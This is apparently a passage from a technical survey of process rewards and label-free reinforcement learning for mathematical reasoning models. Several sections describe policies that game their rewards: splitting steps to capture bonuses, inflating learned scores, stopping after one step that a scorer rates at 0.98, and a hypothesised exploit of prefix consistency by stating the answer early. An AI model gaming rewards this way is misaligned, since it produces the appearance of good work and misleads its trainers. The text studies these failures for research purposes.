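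On 1,700 wrong solutions in which people had marked the first error, the detector found the exact step 63.2% of the time. It placed the error too early in 25.0% of cases, too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. Placing the error too early does little damage because the steps that earn the bonus are still correct, while placing it too late gives the bonus to a mistake.

The first version of VPPO rewarded the whole opening before the first error, and the policy began to write many more steps. The prompt asks for numbered steps, and one mistake makes a whole step count as wrong. The policy could split a long step into shorter ones so that the correct part came before the error and earned the bonus. On one algebra problem, the trained model used 26 steps, some of which only restated the question.

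Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward to the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the question prompt. Short steps inserted just before the error then mostly received no reward. The number of steps stopped climbing, and average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter base model rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. GRPO had reached 33.7%, so the fix accounted for 1.0 of the 1.7 percentage points gained over GRPO.

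### Why the gains add up to the final reward

Let $V_0$ be the value before the first step and $V_t$ the value after step $t$. Give each step the change it causes, $c_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$. Over $T$ steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = V_T - V_0.$$

Take the question whose answer is 12, which the policy solves a quarter of the time, and two rollouts with four steps each:

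| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, rollout ending in 12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 | |
| Gain | | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.75 |
| Value, rollout ending in 15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Gain | | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The gains in each rollout sum to its ordinary reward, 1 or 0, minus the solve rate of 0.25. GRPO already does a similar subtraction, using the group's average reward. The gains add no information about whether a rollout is correct beyond the answer check, but they divide the credit differently. Step 3 gets most of the credit in one rollout and most of the blame in the other, while both openings get +0.25.

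A bad estimate at an intermediate step also leaves the sum unchanged. If a scorer gives the correct rollout 0.5 instead of 0.9 after step 3, the reward for step 3 falls by 0.4 and the reward for step 4 rises by 0.4.

Dividing the same total reward differently among the steps still changes training. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of a two-token response whose value rises from 0 to 1 after the first token and falls back to 0 after the second. The gains of +1 and −1 cancel, but the update raises the probability of the first token and lowers that of the second, whereas spreading the total of zero over both would change neither. If the values are the current policy's own true values, weighting steps by their gains gives the same update on average as the final reward, usually with less noise. If the values come from weaker students or a fixed scorer, the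 average update may differ.

Even when every rollout fails, gains can provide a training signal from continuations that reached the known answer. If no continuation reaches it, all the values and gains are zero.

An older theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) covers the related case of adding such differences to an existing reward. According to the restatement in *TACO* (2026), which describes a method for training models to use tools, adding the change in any score of the current state leaves the best policies unchanged, as long as the score is zero once the task ends. *Length Value Model* (2026) states that the score must also stay fixed during training.

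Neither PUM nor VPPO meets the condition about the end of the task. The sum of PUM's gains depends on the scorer's rating of the complete solution, not on an answer check, and VPPO lets a wrong rollout keep its bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which solutions training prefers. When VPPO's bonus was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, close to the full reward, its average on the 4-billion-parameter base model fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's.

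### Results in reinforcement learning

Zhou, Cao and Ye trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PUM's gains, computed over at most eight segments per response. They compared it with a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels and with PQM, a scorer trained on values. These are the average accuracies on four groups of mathematics benchmarks, weighted by number of questions:

| Scorer | Scorer's rewards alone | Combined with GRPO |
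|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.2% |
| Step correctness | 47.9% | 53.6% |
| PQM | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| PUM | 57.2% | 58.1% |

The combined method answered 26 more of the 902 questions than GRPO alone. Nineteen of the 26 come from MATH500, whose questions resemble the ones used to train the scorer, so the evidence for a broader benefit is weak.

With either of the two rival scorers alone, accuracy rose and then collapsed as the policy wrote longer responses that scored well. The step-correctness reward is positive for every step that scores above 0.5, which may have encouraged padding. That can't explain PQM's collapse, because its rewards were differences between successive values. The sum of those differences still depends on a learned score for the finished solution, which a policy can learn to inflate.

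PUM's clearest advantage was on 5,700 hard problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. After 20 training steps, PUM alone was about 21 points ahead of GRPO, which needed roughly 5.4 times as many steps to approach the same level.

Liu and colleagues tested VPPO on eight sets of mathematics problems, averaging over 16 samples per question. Since VPPO omits the division by the standard deviation, the fairest comparison is with GRPO modified in the same way:

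| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

VPPO improves on the modified GRPO by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues chose separately for base and instruction-tuned models whether a rewarded opening may ever get a negative advantage, and reversing that choice shrinks the improvement to between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Adding the process reward model's average step score to the final reward did worse than GRPO on all three models. VPPO also raised pass@128, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 128 samples, by 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 points over ordinary GRPO on two years of AIME problems.

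### Where each method uses the known answer

| Method | Use of the known answer |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Marks every sampled continuation right or wrong, to label steps for training a scorer |
| Jia and colleagues' scorer | Marks each complete solution right or wrong, to train the scorer |
| Forced answers | Marks the answers at every cut, and the final answer, throughout reinforcement learning |
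| PUM | Marks the students' continuations, to train the scorer; also marks final answers when combined with GRPO |
| P2S | Prompts the reference solution, selects it, scores the last segment and supplies the ordinary reward |
| VPPO | Separates correct rollouts, which earn the full reward, from wrong ones, which go to the error detector |

Only a trained scorer can later be used on questions without known answers. PUM in effect used its scorer this way when it trained only the policy, but the scorer had learned from students' attempts at MATH problems that came with an answer key.

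## Scoring partial solutions when the answer is unknown

Without a known answer, a training program can still continue a partial solution many times and record where it ends up, but it can't tell which endings are right. Researchers have built several signals from this kind of evidence. They have tried only some of them in training:

| Signal | Tested for choosing answers | Tested in training |
|---|---|---|
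| Prefix consistency: a solution, cut partway and regenerated, returns to its answer | Yes | No |
| Prefix consensus: many solutions open in a similar way | Yes, to save computing | No |
| CoVo: a solution's intermediate steps favour its own final answer | No | Yes, as a reward |
| Unsupervised process reward model: a language model's own probabilities locate the first error | Yes | Yes, as a reward |
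| Unsupervised prefix fine-tuning: the model imitates its own opening tokens | No | Yes, but without a reward |

### Replacing the known answer with a pseudo-label

The most direct way to adapt an existing method to unlabelled questions is to replace the known answer with a pseudo-label, such as the most frequent answer in the group. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) describes PPPO, a method that keeps the opening of each rollout, samples several continuations, and rewards the opening for every resulting solution that reaches the known answer. The adapted version would count solutions that reach the pseudo-label instead, and the rewards would be the same whenever the pseudo-label is correct.

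To see what happens if it is wrong, let $V_t(y)$ be the probability, after step $t$, that the solution ends in answer $y$. With $y$ as the target, step $t$ earns the credit $c_t(y) = V_t(y) - V_{t-1}(y)$. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 after every step, so the credits for any one step cancel out:

$$\sum_y c_t(y) = 0.$$

If 12 and 15 are the only possible answers, then $c_t(15) = -c_t(12)$, so choosing the wrong one as the target flips the sign of every step's credit.

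With more possible answers, the reversal is usually less exact. Take the two four-step rollouts from the previous section, for the question whose answer is 12. If half of all rollouts end in 15, the credits could be:

| Rollout | Target | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 12 | 12 (known answer) | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.75 |
| Ends in 12 | 15 (pseudo-label) | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
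| Ends in 15 | 12 (known answer) | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Ends in 15 | 15 (pseudo-label) | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.15 | +0.50 |

All eight signs flip. The rollout that ends in 15 goes wrong at step 3, and that step gets the most credit when the pseudo-label is the target. A majority-vote reward on the final answer would spread the undeserved credit over the whole trace, while step-by-step scoring concentrates it on the mistake. Step-by-step scoring therefore does more harm than a final-answer reward when the label is wrong.

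The reversal does not affect every step. A step that rules out the rarer wrong answers, 9 and 20, can make both 12 and 15 more likely, in which case it earns positive credit whether the target is 12 or 15.

Sampling more continuations per prefix gives a more precise estimate of each answer's share of the vote, but it doesn't help find the right label. The policy wrote the prefixes itself, so an answer's probability averaged over all prefixes is just its overall probability.

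### Prefix consistency

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, look at whether a solution returns to the same answer. They cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, have the model write the rest again, and compare the new answer with the original. They tried this with five reasoning models on one set of science problems and three sets of competition mathematics. On average, correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. These are five of them:

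| Model | Problems | Correct answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.719 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.669 |
| Nemotron3-30B | Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% | 0.801 |
| Ministral3-14B | AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 26.1% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron2-9B | FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.537 |

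AUROC is the chance that a correct trace scores higher than a wrong trace for the same problem, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a single regeneration, the result either reproduces the trace's answer or doesn't, so the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the reproduction rates of correct and wrong traces.

Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. It was compared with several measures of the model's confidence, based on either token probabilities or asking the model how sure it was. On Ministral3-14B, the token-probability measures scored between 0.32 and 0.42, worse than guessing, while prefix consistency scored between 0.65 and 0.76. On Nemotron2-9B, asking the model whether its answer was true worked better than prefix consistency on three of the four problem sets.

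Iwase and colleagues use the signal to weight votes. An answer gets a full vote if both a trace and its regeneration produce it, and a smaller vote if only one does. The smaller vote was an eighth of a full vote in the version that generally worked best on the hardest problems. With these weights, voting reached 99% of the possible improvement from plain majority voting while generating fewer tokens, by a median factor of 4.6 and a maximum of 21.

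### When reproducibility can overturn a majority

Iwase and colleagues also prove when weighted voting finds the correct answer in the limit of many samples. Suppose that a problem has one correct and one wrong answer, that the model reproduces them at rates $r_C$ and $r_W$, and that $r_C > r_W$. Then weighted voting succeeds if the share $\pi$ of correct first answers satisfies

$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W},$$

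whereas plain majority voting needs $\pi > \tfrac12$. With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, the threshold is $22.3/(66.0+22.3)$, or about 25%.

Suppose 30 of 100 traces are correct. The correct answer loses a plain vote 30 to 70. About 20 of the 30 correct traces return to their answer ($30 \times 0.66$), compared with about 16 of the 70 wrong ones ($70 \times 0.223$). The pairs that switch answers contribute equally to both sides, so the correct answer wins 20 to 16.

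The 25% figure is only an illustration, because 66.0% and 22.3% are averages over 73 problems and the theorem applies to one problem at a time. Models also reproduce correct answers less often on harder problems, so the true threshold is probably higher than 25% on problems where the majority answer is wrong.

There is a more serious difficulty. In the example, about 54 wrong traces switch to the correct answer and only about 10 correct traces switch to the wrong one. If the cut came at a fixed token, say the thousandth, that would be impossible. The original ending and the regenerated one would both be random continuations of the same prefix, so either could equally well have come first. Switches from wrong to right would have to be as common as switches from right to wrong. If a share $s$ of all traces switches each way, the reproduced shares are

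$$\text{correct: } \pi - s, \qquad \text{wrong: } (1-\pi) - s.$$

With two possible answers and a fixed cut, weighting by prefix consistency picks the same winner as plain voting in the long run, because subtracting the same amount from both sides leaves the majority ahead.

Iwase and colleagues cut each trace at 75% of its length, so the position of the cut depends on how the original trace ended. The symmetry is therefore only approximate, which leaves some room for the theorem to apply. But the improvement more plausibly comes from problems with many wrong answers. Suppose that 30% of prefixes always lead to 12, the correct answer, and the other 70% lead to 15 half the time and otherwise to scattered errors. Then 15 wins the plain vote, 35% to 30%. If only reproduced answers count, 12 wins, 30% to 17.5%, because a prefix that leads to 15 half the time gives 15 twice in a row only a quarter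 of the time.

The same effect can favor a wrong answer. If prefixes leading to 15 always return to it, while those leading to the correct answer return to it less often, prefix consistency can demote a correct answer that had won the plain vote. GPT-OSS-120B produced both correct and wrong answers on 73 FrontierScience problems. The correct answer had the largest reproduced share on 64.4% of them, and a wrong answer generally did on the rest.

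### Agreement among openings

Jindal, Akuthota and colleagues (2026), in *The Path of Least Resistance*, look for agreement much earlier. They sample up to 51 openings of 256 tokens each, group them by the words they share, and finish only the openings in the largest group. A majority vote over those solutions gives the final answer.

This usually saved 40% to 60% of the tokens with little change in accuracy. The clearest exception was the model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell from 76.7% to 66.7%, a loss of three of the 30 problems. On GSM8K, the grouping was only weakly associated with correctness (at most 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). Most of the savings came from skipping solutions that would have repeated the others.

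This prefix consensus would make a poor reward, because a policy could raise its score by opening every solution with the same restatement of the question. An unusual approach that worked would also score lower than a common one that failed.

### How a policy could exploit prefix consistency

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on prefix consistency. The reward would be easy to compute. For each rollout, the program would cut the trace, regenerate the ending a few times, and set the reward to the fraction of new answers that match the original. Regenerating once from the 75% mark adds only about a quarter to the compute for a rollout.

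For a prefix $p$ at a fixed position, the expected reward is

$$\sum_y \Pr(y \mid x, p)^2,$$

the chance that two continuations agree. As with VeriFree's reward for a sampled answer, it is highest when the answer is settled, whether right or wrong.

A policy can earn this reward most easily by committing to an answer early. Suppose one trace contains careful reasoning towards 12 and has a 60% chance of ending there when regenerated from the cut. Another trace gives 15 in its first line and then only argues for that answer, so 98% of regenerations end in 15. If the first trace does end in 12, the rewards are about 0.60 and 0.98, so training favours the second trace.

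A policy could also pad its solutions. If it solves a problem in 400 tokens and then adds 200 tokens of checking, the 75% cut falls at token 450, after the answer has been written. The regenerated part is then unlikely to change the answer, so the reward is high even if the first 400 tokens contain an error.

The reward would also discourage late corrections. For example, a trace might be leading to 15 until it corrects an error near the end and reaches the right answer, 12. Few regenerations from before the correction will include it, so most will end in 15. The correct trace then gets a low reward, and training makes such corrections rarer.

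Training on prefix consistency would reinforce models' existing tendency to settle on an answer before they finish reasoning. Iwase and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. They also cite work that found that on easy problems, the answer could be read from a model's internal state well before the visible reasoning ended.

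Cutting solutions at random points would reduce the reward from padding, but an answer in the first line would remain after almost any cut. Having a frozen copy of the model write the continuations wouldn't help much either, since the copy would probably follow an answer already stated in the text.

It would be safer to use prefix consistency to choose the pseudo-label and then reward every rollout that matches it. A carefully reasoned trace would then earn the same reward as one that merely sticks to the same answer. Traces of the second kind could still make a wrong answer win the vote, so this would weaken the exploit without removing it.

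### Which answer the intermediate steps favour

CoVo, a method from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, is a reward of a similar kind that researchers have used in training. It needs no regeneration. The program samples several rollouts, collects their different final answers, and measures after each step how close the trace is to each of them. The distance from state $s_i$ (the question and the first $i$ steps) to answer $y$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

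$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j}).$$

*Consistency* is the fraction of states that are closer to the trace's own final answer than to any rival. *Volatility* is the position of the last state that is closer to a rival, divided by the number of states. Suppose a trace has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and its final answer is 12. If states 0, 1 and 4 are closer to a rival answer, 15, the trace's consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues found that correct traces tended to approach their final answers early and stay close, while wrong ones took longer to settle.

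All rollouts with the same final answer share one reward. CoVo turns each trace into an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds up the arrows for the $G$ rollouts that share an answer and divides the length of the result by $G$:

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\right\rVert.$$

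Volatility hardly affects this reward, although Zhang and colleagues present it as rewarding high consistency and low volatility together. If only one rollout gives an answer, the reward is the length of its arrow, which is its consistency. If several rollouts give the answer with the same volatility, that volatility has no effect, however high it is. Only differences in volatility reduce the reward, and by at most about 12%, because all the angles lie between 0 and 1 radian. CoVo's reward for an answer is therefore close to the average consistency of the traces that reached it.

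Because of the division by $G$, an answer gets no direct bonus for being popular, so a rare answer can earn more than the majority answer. This is the main difference from majority voting. CoVo also adds a "curiosity" bonus for less predictable text, to keep the rollouts from becoming too similar. Neither part of the reward prevents a trace from committing to an answer early. A trace that states its answer in the first step will be closest to that answer from then on, whether or not the answer is right.

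Zhang and colleagues trained on questions with the answers removed and tested on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The averages were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO with known answers | Majority vote (TTRL) | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 55.0% |

CoVo and majority voting both did as well as training with known answers. More than half of CoVo's 0.6-point lead over majority voting on Qwen comes from a single AMC23 question. These results give little reason to think that scoring the intermediate steps adds much beyond comparing final answers. He et al. group CoVo with the rewards based on agreement among samples.

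### A step scorer trained without labels

People can often spot a bad step in a solution without knowing the answer, and language models can do this to some extent. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses this ability to train a process reward model without labelled steps or known answers.

They show a language model a solution with a mark after each step, a plus for correct or a minus for wrong, and read off the probability that the model gives to each mark. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

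$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. Suppose that a solution has three steps and the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first error then falls in step 1 with probability 0.10, in step 2 with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, and in step 3 with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50$. The remaining 0.22 is the probability that there is no error.

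Picking the most probable error position amounts to using an ordinary prompted judge. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on this by scoring about 13 solutions together. They put the solutions, with error positions marked, one after another in the same prompt, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then add up the scores and train a process reward model to choose error positions that give a high total.

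This joint score can rise regardless of what the solutions contain. If every solution is marked wrong at the first step, or every solution is marked error-free, the later marks become easy to predict and the total increases. To prevent this, Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the marks follow these two patterns. They also reward the process reward model for keeping some uncertainty about where the error is.

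The scorer and the process reward model both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The training solutions came from PRM800K, without its human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the result with the prompted judge on ProcessBench, which contains solutions whose first errors people have marked. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones:

| Source of problems | Prompted judge | Unsupervised process reward model |
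|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The gains are large, but the detector is still weak on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, it located the error in 34% of flawed solutions, compared with 19% for the judge.

The unsupervised model chose the best of eight solutions about as well as a supervised counterpart trained on the same solutions with human labels. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the unsupervised model averaged 60.1% and the supervised one 60.0%. The unsupervised model's advantage over majority voting was clearest when the solutions came from small models. With 256 samples from a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, it was up to 6.9 points ahead.

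### The unsupervised scorer as a reward

In reinforcement learning, Gadetsky and colleagues gave each response roughly the lowest score among its steps, so that one bad step would spoil a solution. The averages on the same three sets of problems were:

| Policy | Known answers | Supervised scorer | Unsupervised scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed | 54.3% |
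| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed | 48.6%* |

The asterisks mark results from the last saved model before the policy began to exploit the reward.

The unsupervised scorer worked better as a reward than the known answers for all three policies. The scorer has 14 billion parameters and the policies have 1.5 or 7 billion, so no model was improving on its own judgement, and some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. Size can't explain the unsupervised scorer's lead over the supervised one, because both started from the same model.

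The two scorers failed in different ways. Policies trained with the supervised scorer learned to write empty or meaningless responses, in one case after about 30 updates. With the unsupervised scorer, the two Qwen2.5-Math policies finished training without trouble, but after about 100 updates Qwen2.5-7B began to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for the value of $c$ in the equation of a parabola through two given points, it replied only that it would start by using the two points, and the scorer gave this reply 0.98 out of 1.

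Scoring a response by its worst step encourages the policy to write fewer steps, because an additional step can never raise the minimum and might lower it. Liu and colleagues found that the policy added steps when their reward covered everything before the first error. In both cases the policy changed how it divided its work into steps, while the reward was designed as if that division were fixed.

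Gadetsky and colleagues then trained another scorer by supervised learning on labels that the unsupervised scorer produced. The policy exploited this one too, by writing the full solution as a single long step, but it didn't give empty responses. The labels therefore seem to affect how a policy exploits a scorer more than the training procedure does. Checking the final answer on 10% of the questions didn't reliably delay the exploitation.

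### Imitating the first few tokens

Solutions to the same question often begin alike, and their openings may not need scoring. In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 500 questions and restarted the model 32 times from points along each solution. When a Qwen2.5-Math model restarted after the first four tokens, it succeeded 85.7% of the time from correct solutions and 86.1% from incorrect ones. The rates diverged only later, as errors appeared in the incorrect solutions.

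Unsupervised prefix fine-tuning samples one opening per question and trains the model to reproduce it. It doesn't compare responses, so there is no reward. The opening is 8 tokens long for a Llama model, 32 for Qwen2.5-Math and 128 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes longer traces. On most datasets, the method uses a complete trace instead for a tenth of the questions, whether or not the trace is right, so that the model doesn't forget how to finish a solution.

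Ji and colleagues compared this with training on complete traces, both unfiltered and filtered. For the filtered version, they sampled 16 solutions to each question and used the known answer to pick a correct one. These are average accuracies over four benchmarks after training on the same 12,000 questions:

| Model | Before training | Full traces, unfiltered | Openings | Full traces, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
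| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4% | 50.4% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.2% | – | 58.7% | 57.2% |

Openings did about as well as filtered traces and took far fewer tokens to sample, for example 0.2 million instead of 36.9 million for Llama. But the gains are small and come from few questions. Solving one more AIME problem accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math gained.

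It is also unclear why the method works. If a model samples text from its own distribution and trains on it under the same prompt, the first update averages to zero, as JEPO's second term does when the policy supplies its own answer. Any systematic improvement must therefore come from a difference in those conditions. It might come from the prompt, because Ji and colleagues add an instruction during training to write only the first step of a solution. Sampling that favours common tokens could also explain it, since that would make the usual openings even more common.

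Whether the full solution is correct appears to make almost no difference. When Ji and colleagues kept only openings from correct solutions, average scores rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

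## Rewarding agreement among sampled answers

The simplest label-free reward uses the majority vote over final answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call training with this reward "test-time reinforcement learning" because they train the policy on a test's questions, without the answers, and then test it on the same questions.

### One update

For each question, the policy samples 64 responses. Their most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label, and GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the responses with the majority-vote reward. When the question is used again, the pseudo-label comes from the updated policy's new responses, so it can change.

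Take a new question and a group of eight rollouts, of which four end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9. Half the rewards are 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with TTRL | With an answer key, if 12 is correct | With an answer key, if 15 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | +1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| 15 | 3 | −1 | −1 | +1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.77 |

If 12 is correct, TTRL makes the same update as it would with an answer key. If 15 is correct, it penalises three right solutions and reinforces four wrong ones, and only the rollout ending in 9 is scored correctly. The pseudo-label would have been 15 if just one of the four rollouts ending in 12 had ended in 15 instead.

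### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. These are average accuracies on single attempts, before and after:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
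| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

TTRL improves scores on mathematics a lot, but only slightly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zuo and colleagues found that it improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 almost as much as training on the same 500 questions with the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model was not just memorising its own majority-vote answers.

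Probably only part of the improvement is better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained 1.5B model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% at the middle level, and used an average of 2,339 tokens on the easiest ones out of a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them with an average of 624 tokens. The untrained model may have failed easy problems because it had not learned to stop and state its answer, which training on a vote can teach it to do even when nobody knows the correct answers. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 17 points, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

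Later results on instruction-tuned models, which can already finish an answer, support the same conclusion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL on five such models and six benchmarks. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 73.2% on MATH-500, about where TTRL had brought the base version, and rose to 77.9%. The paper reports the last checkpoint of each run instead of the best. By that measure, TTRL beat the starting model in 23 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations, fell below it in four, and collapsed in three.

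### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first pseudo-labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up 16.6% of responses on average. When the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong answers therefore differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

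The 92% overstates how good the training signal is, because GRPO doesn't weight all rewards equally. Suppose that 10 of 64 responses share a wrong answer, 4 are correct, and the other 50 are scattered errors. If the shared wrong answer is rewarded, 50 of the 64 rewards are right, or 78%. But each of the ten responses with that answer gets an advantage of +2.32, while each of the others gets −0.43. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so half of their total magnitude goes toward making one wrong answer more likely.

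### A policy that beats the vote it learned from

This kind of training should raise a model's accuracy no higher than its initial maj@64, the share of questions on which the most frequent of 64 sampled answers is correct. The reward favours whichever answer is already most common on each question, so at best the model should learn to give that answer every time.

TTRL went well past that ceiling. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) cite the clearest case in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. On MATH-500, the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 64 samples (maj@64) rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The trained model's single attempts scored 83.4%, which also beat the original model's majority vote. On at least 94 of the 500 questions, the majority answer changed from wrong to right, even though the reward initially favoured the wrong answer.

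Zuo and colleagues point out that the pseudo-labels improve as the policy improves. This explains why progress continues once it has begun, but not how the first wrong majority answers became right. Wilson and colleagues look for an explanation in how questions are batched, since each update combines many questions and changes the weights used to answer all of them.

### Grouping answers by meaning

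TTRL needs answers that a program can compare. EMPO, or entropy-minimised policy optimisation, extends voting to answers in words. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, first sort the $G$ responses into clusters whose final answers mean the same thing. Each response then earns its cluster's share of the group:

$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G},$$

where $c(i)$ is the cluster that contains response $i$.

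This also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one. In the group of eight above, the rewards are 0.5 for 12, 0.375 for 15 and 0.125 for 9, which GRPO converts into advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. EMPO mostly penalises the single 9 and hardly separates the two leading answers. If 15 is correct, EMPO penalises its three rollouts much less than TTRL does.

The average reward in a group is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of responses in cluster $c$. It is largest when all responses agree, which is also when the *semantic entropy*, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, is zero. EMPO skips questions with very high $H$, because the vote is unreliable, and questions with very low $H$, because further training would only add overconfidence.

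For mathematics, a rule-based parser matches the answers. For other subjects, Zhang and colleagues use a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier built to judge whether a student's answer agrees with a reference answer. They replace the reference with one of the policy's own answers, so the verifier judges only whether two answers are equivalent. Its quality still matters a great deal, because the policy frequently learned to exploit the reward when DeBERTa, a weaker model, did the matching.

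On five sets of mathematics problems, EMPO raised the average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with known answers. For general reasoning, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from many subjects and tested them on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Before training | Five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
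| 3B | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| 7B | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| 14B | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

Five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, produce most of EMPO's large gain over the untrained model at every model size, and slightly more than the whole gain at 3B.

### Where voting has nothing to count

The answers in words were still short. Zhang and colleagues dropped questions that contained "prove" or "proof" or whose reference answer was longer than 128 characters. The reference answers therefore helped to choose the training data, though they were not used in the reward. More generally, as He and colleagues point out, voting needs a way to extract answers and a rule for comparing them, and many tasks have neither.

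Voting can fail on such tasks. Sampled stories all differ, so each would form its own cluster and receive a reward of $1/G$. Attempts at a proof all end with the statement to be proved, so comparing conclusions would put them all in one cluster, whether or not the proofs are sound. In both cases, all rewards in the group are equal and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

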